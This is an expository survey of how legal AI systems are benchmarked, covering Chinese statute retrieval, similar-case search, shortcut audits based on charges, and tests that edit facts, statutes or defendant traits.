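Search lowered the scores of four of the seven models. A likely reason is that the five search results contained only about 27% of the articles the experts had marked, so most of what the models received was irrelevant. Giving the models the correct articles raised every score compared with giving them none, but usually by less than half a point. Claude scored higher with the search results than with the correct articles. The simple split can't explain this, because it would make the loss from imperfect search negative. Perhaps the extra articles were useful even though the experts hadn't marked them, or the judge gave higher scores to the way Claude wrote when it had more material.

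Li and colleagues told the judge that an expert's reference answer deserves about 8 out of 10. Given the correct articles, Qwen scored 7.37, which is 2.63 below the top of the scale but 0.63 below the expert answer. Only the 0.63 gap is reasonable evidence that Qwen applied the articles poorly, and even that is uncertain because Qwen was grading its own answers.

The team also counted how many of the experts' keywords appeared in each response. On this measure the correct articles helped much more, raising Qwen's score from 40.8% to 53.2%. But a model can include more keywords just by copying phrases from the article.

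An earlier experiment by Su and colleagues shows that the better retriever on one test may not produce better answers on another. ChatGPT correctly answered 18.7% of case questions from China's judicial examination without articles, 23.3% with articles retrieved by BM25, and 19.3% with articles from the retriever that had easily beaten BM25 on STARD. That retriever had been trained on the public's questions, so it may have been less suited to the formal language of an exam. The experiment did not test how ChatGPT performed when given the correct articles.

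Supplying articles even made one model, Baichuan, worse at predicting charges. With the articles BM25 retrieved, its accuracy on CAIL2018 cases fell from 85.0% to 76.6%. The team suspects that Baichuan had been trained on the dataset, in which case the articles may have interfered with its recall of memorized answers. *CitaLaw* (2024) likewise tests models with and without references. It supplies one retrieved article for lay questions, and an article and three past cases for practitioners' questions, so the results on practitioners' questions combine the effects of statute search and case search.

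### When better recall doesn't help

The clearest evidence on how recall relates to answers comes from the United States. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions from bar exams, which US lawyers must pass to practise, and 6,853 yes/no questions about state housing law. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores, in per cent, with the same subtraction as in the invented example:

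| Questions | No passage | Search results | Correct passage | Lost to search | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 49.73 | 50.23 | 62.76 | 12.53 | 37.24 |
| Housing law | 48.18 | 71.71 | 77.98 | 6.27 | 22.02 |

Search helped a great deal with housing law but hardly at all with the bar exam. The retriever's top ten results included a relevant statute for 69% of the housing questions, but they included the marked passage for only 14% of the bar questions. In both sets, however, the model made more errors when given the correct passage than imperfect search added.

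Better recall did not always improve the answers. Adding an outline of the legal issues to each housing question raised the share of questions with a relevant statute in BM25's top ten results from 40.8% to 51.1%. Yet the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small model, fell from 66.4% to 66.2%. Llama processed the ten results one at a time and gave the answer with the highest confidence, so an irrelevant statute could determine the final answer if it led to high confidence.

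Even when a model uses what it finds, the possible gain may be small. If finding the correct passage is all that matters,

gain in accuracy ≈ gain in recall × (score with correct passage − score with no passage)

On the bar exam, Llama scored 37.8% without a passage and 57.4% with the correct one. Ten more points of recall should therefore add only about two points of accuracy (0.10 × 19.6). The German results fit this estimate. Zubaer and colleagues compared eight retrieval methods, whose recall ranged from 8.5% to 23.9% when the models received 50 results. No method raised exam essay scores by more than 4.1 points out of 100 compared with using no statutes, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any method.

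All of these models are older or weaker than the best of late 2026. In the Thai tests described earlier, which used the same three conditions, Claude Fable 5.1 lost only 0.26 points out of 10 to imperfect search and was still 1.96 points short of full marks when given the correct sections. Stronger models can also make answers useless for comparing search methods. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), the model's accuracy on a Polish legal exam was at its ceiling, so the scores couldn't be used to tell which method found the law better. To get different scores from the three conditions, a tester needs questions that the model can't answer from memory, such as those about articles amended after its training ended.

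## Testing the search for similar cases

A judge who has found the relevant articles may want to see how other courts applied them. China requires judges to search for similar past cases in a growing range of matters, so that courts treat like cases alike. A case-search test measures how well a system finds such cases. The system receives the facts of one case, called the query, and a set of past judgments, called candidates. It ranks the candidates by how similar they are to the query, and a program compares the ranking with the grades lawyers gave the candidates.

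The best systems score 0.85 to 0.88 out of 1 on the main Chinese tests. However, a June 2026 audit by Liu, Tan and Liu, *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval*, found that on one of these tests, putting cases with the query's charge first does about as well. A high score on that test may therefore not show a good grasp of the law. Construct validity means whether a score measures the ability it is said to measure.

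### Three sets of criminal cases

*LeCaRD* (Ma, Shao and colleagues, 2021) is a test with 107 queries from published criminal cases. In one query, a bank customer leaves a card in a cash machine with the password already entered, and the next user notices and withdraws 6,500 yuan. The dataset lists two charges for this query, fraud and credit-card fraud. A lawyer working on this case would probably want to see other cases about cards left in machines, whatever the courts called the crime.

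Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *LeCaRDv2*, expanded the test to 800 queries. They took 600 from the 50 most common charges, 12 for each, so that theft does not dominate as it does in CAIL2018. To vary the difficulty, they chose six of the 12 for each charge from cases where a charge-prediction model was wrong. Another 100 queries come from appeals and retrials, where lawyers are more likely to disagree, and the last 100 involve disputes about procedure, such as whether the police obtained evidence illegally.

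The third test comes from CAIL2022, the 2022 Chinese AI and Law challenge. Case search was one of the challenge's eight tasks, according to Tsinghua University's *Technological evaluation*. The full set has 130 queries, but the audit uses only the 40 hard ones from the second stage.

| | LeCaRD | LeCaRDv2 | CAIL2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 107 | 800 | 130 |
| Candidates for each query | 100 | 55,192 | 100 |
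| Relevant cases per query (average) | 10.33 | 20.89 | 11.53 |

All three tests cover only criminal law. *C3RD*, a separate dataset, has 1,146 civil queries.

### Choosing which cases to grade

Lawyers can't compare every query with 55,192 judgments, so test builders use existing search methods to pick the most promising candidates. This is called pooling. For LeCaRD, three keyword methods chose 100 candidates per query. The lawyers graded 30 of them, and the rest count as irrelevant.

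Li and colleagues wanted a more varied pool for LeCaRDv2. They combined keyword search, a dense retriever and a third method that compares the articles cited in the two judgments. The third method gives an article more weight if few cases cite it:

weight of an article = log(number of cases in the collection / number of cases that cite it)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases cite Article 67, on confession, and 10 cite Article 269. With natural logarithms, sharing Article 67 adds 0.7 to the similarity of two cases, while sharing Article 269 adds 4.6. For the phone case, this method would give higher scores to other cases in which a thief turned violent to escape. The team merged the three sets of results into a pool of 100, then used three prize-winning systems from the 2021 competition to cut it to 30 for grading.

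When a system searches the whole collection, it gets no credit for finding a highly relevant judgment that all the pooling methods missed, because that judgment has no grade. For this reason, Deng, Mao and Dou (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Legal Case Retrieval via Knowledge-Guided Case Reformulation*, had systems reorder only the candidates in each query's pool, and the audit mostly does the same. According to *JUREX-4E* (2025), some papers test on LeCaRDv2 with about 55,000 candidates and others use a subset of 1,390, so two LeCaRDv2 scores may come from tasks of very different difficulty.

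### How the lawyers grade

Guidance from the Supreme People's Court defines similar cases by their basic facts, the issues in dispute and the application of law. Li and colleagues adapted this into three aspects for their graders to use when comparing cases. "Characterisation" covers what crime the facts amount to, "penalty" covers what affects the sentence, such as the offender's record, and "procedure" covers disputes about how the authorities handled the case.

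Characterisation has four levels, which depend on the crime's constituent elements and on the concrete circumstances. Here is how they might apply to the phone case, with invented candidates:

| Level | Elements | Circumstances | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different | Different | A driver of an overloaded truck hits a cyclist |
| 2 | Different | Similar | A shoplifter pockets a phone and leaves unnoticed |
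| 3 | Similar | Different | A burglar takes jewellery, then threatens the returning owner with a knife to get away |
| 4 | Similar | Similar | A customer hides a watch in her sleeve and hits the clerk who stops her at the door |

The shoplifter's story is closer to the query than the burglar's, but the burglar's case gets the higher level because it involves the same legal rule.

Graders then give an overall grade, which tests use. No formula connects it to the three aspects, so graders have to weigh them. The 41 graders all specialised in criminal law and had passed the national legal qualification exam. Each pair of cases received grades from three of them, which the team averaged. The graders' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.519. The paper presents this as a sign of high quality, but statisticians usually call a value near 0.5 moderate.

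### NDCG@10

The usual score for these tests is NDCG@10, which measures how well a system orders its first ten results. Overall grades run from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). In the version that Deng and colleagues and the audit use, a result with grade r has a gain of 2^(r−1), or zero if r is 0. Grades 1, 2 and 3 are therefore worth 1, 2 and 4. The program divides each gain by a discount that grows with the result's position, then adds them up:

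DCG@10 = sum over positions i = 1 to 10 of gainᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Finally, it divides this total by the total for the best possible order, so that a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose there are only three candidates, and a system returns them in an order with grades 2, 3 and 0:

system's order: 2/1 + 4/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.52

best order (3, 2, 0): 4/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 5.26

NDCG = 4.52 / 5.26 = 0.86

The system put the best case second and still scored 0.86, which is about what the leading systems score on the real tests.

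The score also depends on how many candidates are good. In 47 of LeCaRDv2's 160 test queries, every graded candidate has grade 2 or 3. The gains for these queries are all 2 or 4, so even the worst possible order scores at least 0.5. Deng and colleagues added ten ungraded cases to candidate pools like these to make them harder.

Small choices in how a test is run make it risky to compare scores between papers. On LeCaRD, BM25 scores 0.731 in the results Ma and colleagues published, 0.692 in those of Deng and colleagues, and 0.682 in the audit. TF-IDF, an older keyword method, scores higher than BM25 in the first set of results and lower in the second. Testers should run every system, including the simple ones, through the same program.

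### Sorting by charge alone

The strongest trained system on LeCaRDv2 in the audit is KELLER, which Deng and colleagues built in 2024. A language model lists the crimes and articles in a judgment, then writes a short summary of the facts for each crime. For each crime in the query, a dense retriever finds the most similar summary in the candidate case, and KELLER adds up these similarity scores. It therefore scores a case about drug trafficking and illegal guns on each crime separately.

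Liu and colleagues compared KELLER and five other systems with a rule that needs no training. The rule puts every candidate with the query's main charge ahead of every candidate without it, and uses BM25 to order the cases within each group. In the phone case, all the robberies would come first, then everything else. These are the NDCG@10 scores:

| | LeCaRDv2 | LeCaRD | CAIL2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
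| Queries scored | 160 | 104 | 40 |
| BM25 | 0.7423 | 0.6823 | 0.7638 |
| Charge rule | 0.8762 | 0.8195 | 0.8314 |
| Best trained system | 0.8774 (KELLER) | 0.8449 (KELLER) | 0.8511 (Qwen3-8B-Reranker) |
| Share of the gap closed | 99.2% | 84.3% | 77.4% |

The last row gives the rule's gain over BM25 as a share of the best system's gain. For LeCaRDv2,

(0.8762 − 0.7423) / (0.8774 − 0.7423) = 0.1339 / 0.1351

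which is 99.2% when calculated from unrounded scores. The 95% interval runs from 86.9% to 114.3%, so the data do not show whether the rule or KELLER is better.

The rule does less well on the other two tests. On LeCaRD, it scores reliably below KELLER. On CAIL2022, it beats KELLER, which scores only 0.8016, but falls below Qwen3-8B-Reranker, a general-purpose model from 2025. The CAIL2022 result is based on 40 queries and could easily change in a new sample. All the systems in the audit are much smaller than the strongest language models of late 2026, which might do much better than the rule.

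The rule uses the charge from the court's verdict, which no lawyer has while a case is pending. In the phone case, the judge may be looking for similar cases to decide whether the charge is theft or robbery. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with charges predicted by a small classifier, which they trained on LeCaRDv2's training queries. The classifier predicted the right charge for 92.5% of LeCaRDv2's test queries, and the rule still closed 76.6% of the gap. On LeCaRD and CAIL2022, the classifier was right only 36.3% and 41.0% of the time, and sorting by its predictions gave little or no benefit.

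Predicting charges also improved searches of a whole collection. The team predicted each query's charge from the first 20 search results, then added a list of cases with that charge to the search. This raised recall at 100 on LeCaRDv2 from 56.0% to 58.5%. Adding cases with the wrong charges lowered recall by about four to five points.

### Why charge predicts the grade

Most of this follows from the grading guideline. The two highest levels of characterisation require similar elements, and the elements largely define the charge. A candidate with the same charge will therefore usually get a good grade. The audit calculated how often candidates had a grade of 2 or 3:

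| Test | Same charge as the query | Different charge |
|---|---|---|
| LeCaRDv2 | 96.8% | 21.5% |
| LeCaRD | 97.4% | 48.6% |
| CAIL2022 | 98.2% | 55.8% |

In all three tests, nearly all candidates with the same charge are relevant. The tests differ in how often candidates with other charges are relevant, and the charge rule works best when they rarely are. The guideline alone can't explain this difference, because LeCaRD's graders also considered elements and circumstances. The mix of candidates in the pools probably matters too.

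Two cases can share a charge but differ in their legal elements. Under Article 269 of the Criminal Law, a thief who uses violence at the scene to resist arrest is guilty of robbery. A mugger who takes a stranger's phone at knifepoint is also guilty of robbery, but not under Article 269. A rule that matches cases by charge treats the two as similar, although the mugging does not help a judge decide what counts as violence "at the scene" of a theft. If graders gave such cases the same grade as real Article 269 cases, the benchmark would not reward a system for telling them apart.

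Liu and colleagues kept only candidate cases with the same charge as the query, to test what trained systems add beyond matching the charge. KELLER led BM25 by 0.103 across the full pools, but by only 0.026 among cases with the same charge (95% interval 0.008 to 0.043). So about a quarter of its advantage came from finding better cases within the same charge.

That fraction is approximate. BM25 scored 0.775 in this analysis but 0.7423 in the main comparison, where KELLER's lead was 0.135, and 0.026 is about a fifth of that larger lead. The experiment also limits how far a good system can pull ahead, since almost all the remaining candidates are relevant and only the order of those graded 2 and 3 matters. In the queries whose candidates had different grades, KELLER's lead was 0.038. On LeCaRD and CAIL2022, the data showed no lead within the same charge.

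### Relevant cases under other charges

A system that favours the query's charge will rank relevant cases with other charges lower. This matters most on LeCaRD, where 916 of the 2,168 cases graded 2 or 3 for relevance, or 42.3%, have no charge in common with the query. Researchers usually count only grade 3 cases as relevant on LeCaRD, and among those the share is 36%.

The audit measured how many relevant cases each system put in its top ten:

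| Relevant cases on LeCaRD | BM25 | KELLER |
|---|---|---|
| Same charge | 36.8% | 65.9% |
| Different charge | 37.6% | 26.4% |

KELLER finds far more of the same-charge cases than BM25 does, but fewer of the others. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because the top ten has room for only about half of a typical query's relevant cases. But KELLER favors same-charge cases even among cases with equal grades, where the grades give no reason to put them first. Among cases with grade 3, it finds 69.4% of those with the same charge and 30.7% of the others.

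When KELLER ranks only cases whose charge differs from the query's, it places a relevant case above an irrelevant one about 80% of the time. In the full ranking, however, it places these cases as a group below those with the same charge as the query. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of reweighting the scores to move the relevant ones up, but none of the usable methods worked on new queries.

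The team tested whether these cases have good grades only because of grading errors or shared vocabulary. They gave a strong language model the facts of the other-charge candidates for 18 queries, without charges or grades, and asked it to rank them by legal and factual similarity. It ranked the relevant case above the irrelevant one about 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a method that counts shared strings of characters. So the facts contain similarities beyond wording. However, 18 queries is a small sample, and a language model is a weak substitute for a lawyer.

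One kind of match the team describes is a theft that becomes a robbery when the thief uses violence to escape. For the phone case, a useful comparison might be a case in which the thief only wrenched his arm free, and the court decided that this was not violence and convicted him of theft. A defence lawyer would want to read that case, but a system that sorts by charge would rank it below ordinary muggings because its charge is theft.

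Search logs suggest that people look for cases under more than one charge. *Diverse legal case search* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2023) examined a week of activity on a commercial case-search engine, including 281 sessions about criminal law. Users searched for more than one charge in 46% of these sessions. In 89%, they clicked on cases that together covered more than one charge. The clicks are weaker evidence than the searches, because one judgment can involve several charges and people also click on results that turn out to be useless.

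### The case for matching by charge

There are good legal reasons to prefer cases with the same charge. A judge who wants to know whether four years is a normal sentence for a robbery needs to look at other robberies. Comparing charges can also prevent a misleading match. Under Article 196 of the Criminal Law, a person who steals a credit card and uses it is guilty of theft. An ordinary theft case may therefore be a better guide than a case of credit-card fraud, even if the facts of the fraud case look more similar.

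Liu and colleagues accept this and call the charge a legitimate signal. They object to treating a high NDCG@10 as evidence of legal reasoning when sorting by charge gets nearly the same score.

Finding the charge is legal reasoning in the phone case, and it arguably is in the benchmark too when a query contains only a neutral account of the facts. But the example query that Deng and colleagues print includes the prosecutors' accusation, which names both arson and the article that covers it, so a system can copy the charge without working it out. This may also be why the audit's classifier did so well on LeCaRDv2, even though Li and colleagues had deliberately included many queries that misled their own classifier.

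To test how much explicit charge names matter, the audit replaced 258 of them with a neutral marker in the facts of both queries and candidates. On LeCaRDv2 and LeCaRD, the scores of five systems changed by less than half a point out of 100. KELLER's fell by about four points, but that figure isn't comparable, because KELLER uses charges as titles for its summaries and the team had to mask those instead. Small drops don't prove that a system doesn't rely on the charge, because the remaining facts can still suggest it, as "set fire to the house" suggests arson.

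### How far to trust the audit

To count the relevant cases with a different charge, a program extracted charges by looking for phrases that end in 罪 ("crime"). It can mistake two names for the same crime for different charges. For example, the full name of the main drug offence covers smuggling, selling, transporting and making drugs (走私、贩卖、运输、制造毒品罪), but many judgments mention only selling (贩卖毒品罪). Merging such variants lowered the share of relevant cases with a different charge on CAIL2022 from 48% to 45%, so this mistake does not explain most of them. The program also produces some garbled names, and the team did not measure how often. A lawyer could check a few hundred pairs by hand to establish how often the charges really differ.

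Some systems may also have been trained on the test material. In case search, unlike judgment prediction, the published judgments do not contain the answers, which are the grades given to pairs of cases. A system trained only on the judgments therefore has a smaller advantage than one trained on the graded pairs. Two of the audited systems were trained on graded pairs from LeCaRDv2. KELLER's builders used the 640 training queries and kept the 160 test queries separate, which is normal practice. The listed training datasets for BGE-M3, a general-purpose retriever, include LeCaRDv2, so its training may have included the test queries as well. The developers of the other trained systems have not disclosed enough to rule out exposure to the test material.

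Possible contamination hardly weakens the main finding. The charge rule isn't trained, so contamination can't raise its score. If contamination had raised KELLER's score, an uncontaminated version would be even less likely to beat the rule. Deng and colleagues also tested KELLER without training on LeCaRDv2, and it scored 0.861, compared with 0.876 after training. Both scores come from their set-up, so they are only roughly comparable with the audit's.

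The audit shows that a system could get a high score on LeCaRDv2 by matching charges, but not that KELLER or any other system does so.

### Checking a new test

Liu and colleagues released their programs as a protocol for other benchmarks. The first step is to run the charge rule and measure how much of the gap between BM25 and the best system it closes. Under the protocol, charge alone is not considered enough to explain the score if the rule falls more than 0.005 short of the best system and closes less than 80% of the gap. The team chose these limits after seeing the results for the three tests, so the limits are best treated as rough guides.

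The protocol also calculates NDCG@10 for each charge and averages the scores across charges, as macro-recall does for charge prediction. On LeCaRDv2, this moved BGE-M3 from third to fourth among the five systems compared. But 21 of the 52 charges had only one or two queries, and without them BGE-M3 moved back ahead. The last step is to mask the charge names. Neither averaging by charge nor masking gave a firm result on any of the three tests, so the charge rule and the comparison within the same charge are more informative.

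A builder can also prevent the problem by grading more candidates that are hard to separate by charge. For the phone case, the pool could include several Article 269 robberies, several muggings, and several thefts in which the court considered whether a scuffle amounted to violence. The builder would remove the prosecutors' accusation from the query and report how many relevant cases the system found under each charge. Civil tests such as C3RD need the same check with the type of dispute in place of the charge, since "private lending" may predict the grades as well as "robbery" does.

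## Changing the facts or the law to test application

A case-search system can score well by matching charges, even if its ranking doesn't depend on the facts that make a case a robbery, such as a phone thief punching a guard. To find out whether a model's answer depends on such facts, a tester can change one of them and ask again. The edit is a controlled change if the tester knows in advance how it should affect the answer. Removing the punch should change the answer from robbery to theft, but changing the phone from black to red should not affect it.

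The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers run many small tests that each check one function. *LJPCheck* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to judgment-prediction systems, because a high overall score gives little information about particular behaviours such as fairness.

### One case, six versions

| Edit to the phone case | Correct charge |
|---|---|
| None | Robbery |
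| The man slips past the guard without touching him | Theft |
| The phone is red instead of black | Robbery |
| The thief is a woman | Robbery |
| The prompt supplies an Article 269 that also requires a weapon | Theft |
| The prompt supplies an Article 269 with new wording but the same meaning | Robbery |

Removing the punch makes V false in the rule U ∧ V ∧ S ∧ P → R, so the rule no longer yields robbery. The weapon edit keeps the facts the same but changes the rule to require a weapon. The man used only his fist, so under the edited article he is guilty of theft, and any injury to the guard is a separate matter.

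A tester who cuts the phone's value to far below the threshold for theft can't assume that the right answer becomes an acquittal. An opinion that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2005 lets courts convict under Article 269 in some low-value thefts, for instance when the violence causes at least a slight injury. The answer then depends on how badly the punch hurt the guard, which the story leaves out. Because even a simple edit can cause this problem, a lawyer should work out the answer to every edited case before testers give it to a model.

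A test needs both kinds of edit. A model that always answers "robbery" is perfectly stable when the phone changes colour, but it misses every edit that should matter. Counting how often the answer changes isn't enough either, because a model that switches from robbery to fraud has changed its answer and is still wrong. A stricter score requires both answers to be right:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers correct / all pairs

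The tester should also run the unedited case more than once. If a model's answer changes in 10% of identical repeats, most of a 12% change rate after editing an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a phone, is ordinary variation.

### Altered criminal cases

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest Chinese test of this kind, with 8,000 pairs of mainland criminal cases built from templates for crimes such as bribery, drug dealing and traffic accidents. Each pair consists of an original case and an altered one, with the articles that apply to each. The altered cases average 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 for the real judgments the team also used, so the important facts are easy to find.

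The team tested GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt, with instructions to reason through the legal elements, and with worked examples. They compared it with LexGuard, their own system built on GPT-5.2. In LexGuard, a language model first rewrites the statutes as formal conditions. Two GPT-5.2 agents, one for the prosecution and one for the defence, then extract facts and propose articles. Finally, a solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, discards any article whose conditions the facts do not meet. In the phone case without the punch, it should discard Article 269.

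| System | Average match with the correct articles | Exact match after edits that should change them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.724 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning instructions | 0.734 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5.2 with worked examples | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| LexGuard | 0.810 | 0.770 |

When an edit should have changed the set of articles, GPT-5.2 gave the wrong set about three times in ten. Prompting reduced these errors slightly.

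LexGuard's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. The paper's breakdown of results by type of edit covers only 296 edits. The weighted average of those results is 0.809, almost exactly the headline score, which therefore probably comes from about 296 pairs and not 8,000. The average also leaves out about 35 of the 296 for which LexGuard failed to return an answer. If those counted as wrong, its score would fall to about 0.71, slightly below GPT-5.2's. The real size of the lead depends on how often GPT-5.2 also failed to answer.

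The breakdown also shows that 16 of the 29 edits labelled "noise", which should have no legal effect, changed the applicable articles. This is probably because one altered case can contain several edits. In the paper's sample record, the edits add an intermediary, a benefit the briber wanted and a voluntary surrender to a bribery case. The expected result is that Article 67, on surrender and confession, now applies. A model could get this right from the surrender alone, without using any of the facts about bribery.

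LexGuard had the most trouble with edits to a defendant's knowledge or role. After these edits, it scored 51% on the articles that define particular crimes, compared with 81% after edits to what the defendant did. Only 24 edits were of the harder type, but the gap makes sense, since a story often states what someone did and leaves the reader to infer what they knew.

A solver can't correct facts that a language model got wrong. In the paper's worked example, a man sold two grams of methamphetamine. The case description mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, and says that he was arrested. The agents turned these facts into earlier convictions and a voluntary surrender. The solver's logic was valid, but it relied on the false convictions when it approved Article 65, on repeat offenders, which requires an earlier prison sentence.

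Chen and colleagues also added text that should change nothing, such as an invented legal authority or an order to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 named the same set of articles before and after in only 5.7% of cases, and LexGuard in 26.0%. This is a strict test, because the real cases used here have about five applicable articles each, and adding or dropping a single one counts as a change. Some of the instability might also appear if the team ran the same unaltered case twice. The attack success rates are even weaker evidence, because they count only cases that the system got completely right beforehand. That leaves about two to four cases for each type of attack in the breakdown for LexGuard.

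In another test, the models chose among similar articles. When at least one applied, GPT-5.2 chose exactly the right ones in 58.6% of cases and LexGuard in 88.7%. GPT-5.2 left out an applicable article in 39.4% of cases and chose a wrong one in 6.4%. Benchmark builders should report these two errors separately, because worked examples reduced the omissions but slightly increased the wrong choices.

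### Invented acquittals

Published judgments contain so few acquittals that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, created some by editing convictions. They took cases from three mainland datasets, CAIL2018, LeCaRD and ELAM, and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant was innocent.

The edits follow a three-step scheme from German criminal law. The court considers first whether the act meets the elements of the crime, then whether it was justified, and then whether the person was responsible for it. To remove an element, the model might reduce the timber that a defendant illegally felled to 3 cubic metres, below the 10 that the crime requires. To add a justification, it might introduce self-defence or necessity. To remove responsibility, it might make the defendant too young or mentally ill. Of every five innocent cases, three lack an element, one has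 a justification and one lacks responsibility.

The language model sometimes made mistakes, such as treating a fracture as a minor injury. Five annotators therefore checked the edited cases in rounds, each reading a random 20%, and corrected the problems they found. They stopped after the fifth round, when the samples contained no more problems.

The tested models were small ones from 2023 and 2024. These are the results on 560 cases from CAIL2018, half of them innocent:

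| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model | 30.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, asked directly for the outcome | 29.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, asked about each of the three steps | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on edited cases with the same three questions | 87.0% |

DISC-LawLLM named the right charge in 61.07% of the guilty cases but recognised none of the innocent ones. CAIL2018 itself contains only guilty defendants, so testing on it would not reveal this failure.

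Accuracy can also overstate the ability of a model that nearly always answers "not guilty". Always giving that answer would get half of these cases right, so 50.7% is not impressive. On the 80 cases from LeCaRD, a version of Qwen2-7B that the team had trained without the three questions reached 52.5% accuracy, but its average F1 across the possible outcomes was only 8.2%, as one would expect if it answered "not guilty" almost every time. Test builders should report accuracy on guilty and innocent cases separately.

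Some of the answer keys are legally doubtful. Zhang and colleagues treat defendants as innocent if they are deaf, mute or blind. Under Article 19 of the Criminal Law, a person who is both deaf and mute, or who is blind, may receive a lighter punishment or none, but is still guilty. If the team used its three types of edit to criminal responsibility equally often, about one in 15 of the innocent cases has the wrong answer, and a model that applies Article 19 correctly loses marks on them.

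Real cases could serve the same purpose. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, propose having models predict prosecutors' decisions instead of judgments. This brings in cases that never reached trial because the evidence was too weak, the suspect was not criminally liable, or the offence did not call for punishment. Researchers would not have to invent facts, but they would seldom find two real cases that differ in only one respect.

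### Edited statutes

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests Chinese judgment prediction by changing the law while keeping the facts fixed. It divides an article into six components: the offender, the act, its object, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions and the sentence. In Article 269, "at the scene" is an objective condition and "in order to resist arrest" is a subjective one. A revision can widen or narrow the scope of a component, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. Combining these gives 31 types of revision.

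Courts have not applied the edited version of a statutory article, so no judgments can provide the correct answers. Han and colleagues instead specify how each edit should affect the prediction, a technique called metamorphic testing. For example, if an edit raises the minimum sentence, the predicted sentence for a case near the old minimum should rise. If an edit adds a condition that the facts do not meet, the model should no longer predict the charge.

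The five systems tested included older neural networks and large language models. All were reliable when the prediction should have stayed the same but struggled when it should have changed. Their reliability means little, since a system that did not use the new article would also pass these tests. The language models adapted better than the other systems only when the revision concerned sentencing.

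All the systems also did better when a change was explicit than when it was implicit. In the phone case, an explicit edit might say that a punch does not count as violence, while an implicit one might limit violence to force that could cause lasting injury. Han and colleagues suspect that the models were matching keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a Taiwanese benchmark, attributes the LawShift results instead to the models falling back on outdated legal ideas from their training. A tester can distinguish these explanations by having the model list the conditions of the supplied article before applying it. If the model lists the new weapon requirement and still convicts the man of robbery, it has identified the requirement but not applied it.

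Newer models did fairly well on a related task in administrative law. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench*, built 2,521 questions from the files of mainland environmental agencies, which can impose penalties themselves. One of its 14 tasks, "Legal Change Disturbance", concerns changes in the law at the penalty stage. The five strongest models had these scores out of 100:

| Model | Legal change | Contradictory evidence |
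|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.6 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 75.0 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 71.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.9 | 27.5 |

These scores don't show that newer models have overcome the weakness reported in LawShift, because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, area of law and scoring. A single figure also combines two errors that a builder would want to separate: ignoring a change that matters and reacting to one that doesn't.

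For the right-hand column, Yang and colleagues took files in which all the evidence agreed and added contradictory items that GPT-5.5 had written and people had reviewed. In one file, an official test found 0.87 mg of phosphate per litre at a farm's outlet, where the limit was 0.5. The farm's own monitor recorded an average of 0.31 on the same day, but its probe was a few metres downstream and had no calibration record. A model passes only if it lists exactly the valid items and exactly the contradictory ones, and explains the conflict. This strict scoring lowers the results, but the gap of more than 40 points still suggests that models handle a rule much better when someone else has already settled the facts, as is the case in most tests with edited facts.

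Edited statutes also help because it is hard to test models on a real amendment when questions are undated. Akarajaradwong and colleagues audited 53 legal benchmarks and found only ten that date every question.

### Traits that should not matter

If only a defendant's gender or ethnicity is changed, the correct judgment usually stays the same. *LLMs on Trial* (July 2025), by Hu, Xue and colleagues, applies this test to models acting as judges. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, the models showed widespread inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy across demographic, substantive and procedural factors.

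Inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy are three different faults. Suppose a tester changes the defendant from a man to a woman in 1,000 robbery cases, and the model's predicted sentence changes in 200. The model is inconsistent in those 200 cases. If 100 of the sentences rise and 100 fall by similar amounts, it favours neither group. If 180 fall, it is biased in favour of women. Its inaccuracy is imbalanced if its predictions are further from the courts' real sentences for one group than for the other. This last measure depends on the courts having treated both groups fairly, so biased judgments can make a fair model look inaccurate.

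Chen and colleagues list many more traits that should not affect a verdict, including wealth, education, household registration and the level of the court, but they report no separate experimental results for any of them. LexGuard's formal rules leave these traits out, so the solver can't use them. But the agents still read the full story, and might describe the same punch as more violent if the man who threw it is poor.

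Some personal traits are legally relevant in some cases. Article 49 of the Criminal Law forbids the death penalty for a woman who is pregnant at the time of trial, and a defendant's age can reduce a sentence. The tester therefore has to check each trait against the rules for that crime and punishment. The tester can change the thief's gender in the phone case because Articles 263, 264 and 269 apply equally to men and women.

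### Swapping the authority

Lawyers may also want to know whether a model's answer depends on the authority it cites. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested this on four European and American datasets, but no Chinese ones.

In most of the tests, the model answers a yes/no question about one legal authority, then the same question about an unrelated one, with the facts unchanged. For example, it might be asked whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters violated the right to private life, and then whether they violated the ban on torture. The CaseHOLD test replaces the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The tests covered seven open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, though not every model was tested on every dataset. Each main comparison used 30 cases per model.

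| Dataset | Jurisdiction | What the team swapped | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | European Court of Human Rights | Article of the human rights convention | 31.0–58.6% |
| SCOTUS | US Supreme Court | Area of law | 30.0–76.7% |
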